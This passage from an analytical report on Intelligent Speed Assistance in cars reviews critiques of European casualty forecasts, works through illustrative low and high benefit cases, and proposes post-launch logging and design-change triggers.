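ETSC's forecast of 25,000 lives saved over 15 years, which the University of Leeds cites, covers the whole package of safety measures in the 2019 Regulation, not ISA alone.

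### The Dresden critique

Unger and Schubert, of an accident research institute in Dresden, challenged the European forecasts in 2018. They pointed out that TRL had reviewed at most 100 crashes and that its estimates ranged from 1.9% to 37%, depending on how confident the assessors were in each case. The Commission nevertheless presented the average, 19%, as a high-confidence figure.

The 19% also seems to apply only to a selected group of crashes. The same TRL analysis predicted that ISA in cars would prevent 168 deaths over five years, which is 19% of about 880, but Britain alone has around 1,700 road deaths a year. Applying the 19% to all road deaths in Europe would therefore be a mistake.

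Unger and Schubert also objected to PROSPER's assumptions. The project assumed that every new car would have satellite navigation by 2010 and that every old car would get ISA within ten years, and neither happened. They also questioned the cost of €25 to €100 per car, and asked why the project had left out the public cost of making and updating maps. Costs don't affect the number of lives saved, but they can determine whether ISA is worthwhile. In New Zealand, Tate and colleagues put the benefits of advisory ISA at about 1.7 times its cost, and found that even a small change in the cost made a big difference to the result.

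A more basic uncertainty is which crashes ISA can prevent. In the German crashes examined in the Dresden report, speeding contributed to 8.2% of injury crashes and 19.1% of fatal crashes. If these figures are complete, even a perfect limiter could prevent at most 19.1% of fatal crashes. An older British forecast that counted only "speed-related" crashes predicted a 16% fall in injury crashes with the most advanced form of ISA, while Carsten and Tate predicted 36%.

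Carsten and Tate reply that every crash is in some way related to speed. They have a point, because an investigator may not list driving 5 km/h over the limit as a cause even when it turned a near miss into a collision, whereas speed-crash models include such cases. But the German figures are good reason to doubt forecasts of 37 or 50%, which would require ISA to prevent many crashes that experienced investigators did not attribute to speeding.

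The motoring federation FIA Region I commissioned the critique, so it isn't a neutral source, but its objections to the sample size and the retrofitting assumption are correct. They show that the European forecasts were unreliable, but they don't show that ISA has no benefit.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that 30% of traffic has ISA. If a country replaced 10% of its cars each year, as Carsten and Tate assumed for Britain, reaching that share would take three years. The low case below describes an ordinary system that most drivers switch off, and the high case describes an accurate intervening system that most leave on. All the inputs are illustrative.

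In the low case, the reduction in harm is 0.3 × 0.2 × (0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.18%. In the high case, it is 0.3 × 0.8 × (0.98 × 0.20 − 0.02 × 0.05 − 0) = 4.68%. If the same percentages applied to the 19,900 people killed on EU roads in 2024, ISA would save about 36 lives a year in the low case and 930 in the high case.

The table shows what happens when only one input changes.

| Input | Low case | High case | Low case with this input improved | High case with this input worsened |
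|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use (u) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy (a) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.28% | 4.2% |
| Benefit where right (b) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.72% | 2.3% |
| Harm where wrong (c) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21% | 4.7% |
| Adaptation (d) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.48% | 3.5% |

How much drivers use ISA has the largest effect on the estimate overall. Lowering use removes three quarters of the benefit in the high case, and raising it quadruples the benefit in the low case. The size of the benefit where ISA is right matters as much as use in the low case but less in the high case. Accuracy has a much smaller direct effect, although better accuracy may persuade more drivers to leave ISA on.

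Adaptation could also turn the benefit into a harm. If d rises from 0.05 to 0.09 in the low case, harm goes up by 0.06% instead of falling. This increase grows with use and would reach 0.24% with ISA on for 80% of driving.

Even the low case may overstate the benefit of a chime. It assumes that ISA prevents 10% of harm where it is right, but the later British forecast for advisory ISA implies that it would prevent only about 5% of fatal crashes. With b at 0.05 and the other low inputs unchanged, ISA would increase harm by 0.09%. This doesn't mean that the chime is harmful, because the long trials mostly found better driving, so the true value of d may be close to zero.

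We can't tell from national death totals which case is right. EU road deaths fell by 2% between 2024 and 2025, according to ETSC's *2026 Annual PIN Report* (2026). That drop is about eleven times the low-case effect, and it could have many causes other than ISA.

### Earlier forecasts and measured results

No study has yet compared an ISA forecast with the crashes that followed, but studies have done so for other aids. Anti-lock brakes, for example, were expected to prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes, but Kahane and Dang found only 1% fewer fatal crashes.

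Forecasts for braking systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists also look optimistic. PROSPECT, a European research project, combined simulations with track tests of new designs. It predicted 69 to 76% fewer deaths in the pedestrian crash types it studied and 82 to 86% fewer in the cyclist crash types. PARTS found in American police records that cars with pedestrian braking had about 9% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

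This comparison is looser than the one for anti-lock brakes. The American cars had earlier and simpler systems, and PARTS included crashes that no such system could prevent, while PROSPECT chose crash types that its designs could address. *PROSPECT project*, from the vehicle-testing company Applus IDIADA, estimates 280 to 336 lives saved a year across the EU by 2030, which is under 2% of road deaths. A percentage from a test track has to be multiplied by the share of crashes it covers and the share of cars that have the system before it is useful for estimating the overall effect.

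Two comparisons are too few to derive a standard correction, but they suggest treating a forecast from tests or simulations as an upper limit until results from ordinary drivers are available.

### What to log after launch

Manufacturers already have to report how much drivers use ISA. To estimate the net effect, they would also need separate figures for habitual speeders and a log of how often ISA's speed limits are wrong, on which roads, and whether they are too high or too low. For each warning, they should record whether the limit was right and whether the driver slowed down.

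Drivers can help find errors, but Tate and colleagues report that both private and fleet users found it difficult to give feedback or get mistakes corrected. A button for reporting a wrong limit would make this easier, and if fifty drivers report the same limit at one junction, it is almost certainly wrong. Drivers are less likely to notice when the system's limit is too high, so researchers can check a random sample of roads for these errors.

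Manufacturers could monitor adaptation by logging following distance and hard braking in volunteers' cars. The most useful comparison would be at places where ISA fails to detect a drop in the speed limit. If drivers with ISA slow down less there than drivers of the same car model without it, they are relying on the system too much.

Manufacturers and regulators should agree before launch on which results will lead to a change of design. The thresholds below are illustrative.

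| Result | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a false limit on a fast road | Any injury, or a cluster of incidents at one place | Switch off automatic slowing there until the map or software is fixed |
| Accuracy, weighted by the risk on each road | Below the break-even level, which is 75% in the low case | Improve the map, and show no limit where the system is unsure |
| Drivers slow down less where ISA misses a sign | 5 percentage points fewer drivers slow down than without ISA | Tell drivers when the system has not confirmed the limit |
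| Habitual speeders switch ISA off | On for less than 30% of their driving after six months | Test a pedal that pushes back instead of a chime |
| Correct warnings have no effect | Drivers slow down no more often than when the warning is silent | Replace the warning |

To check the last result, a manufacturer could silence a small random share of warnings in volunteers' cars and compare what drivers do with and without a warning. Otherwise, it would credit ISA even when drivers were about to slow down anyway.

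These triggers use behaviour because crashes accumulate too slowly. In the high case, cars with ISA have 15.6% less harm than cars without it. By the sample-size formula given earlier, researchers would need about 600 crashes in the group without ISA to detect a fall in crashes of that size. In the low case, the difference is only 0.6%, and they would need about 430,000. Regulators should still link crash records to vehicle registrations from the first day, because an effect as large as the high case would show up within a few years. If it doesn't, they can rule out the high forecast long before they can test the low one.
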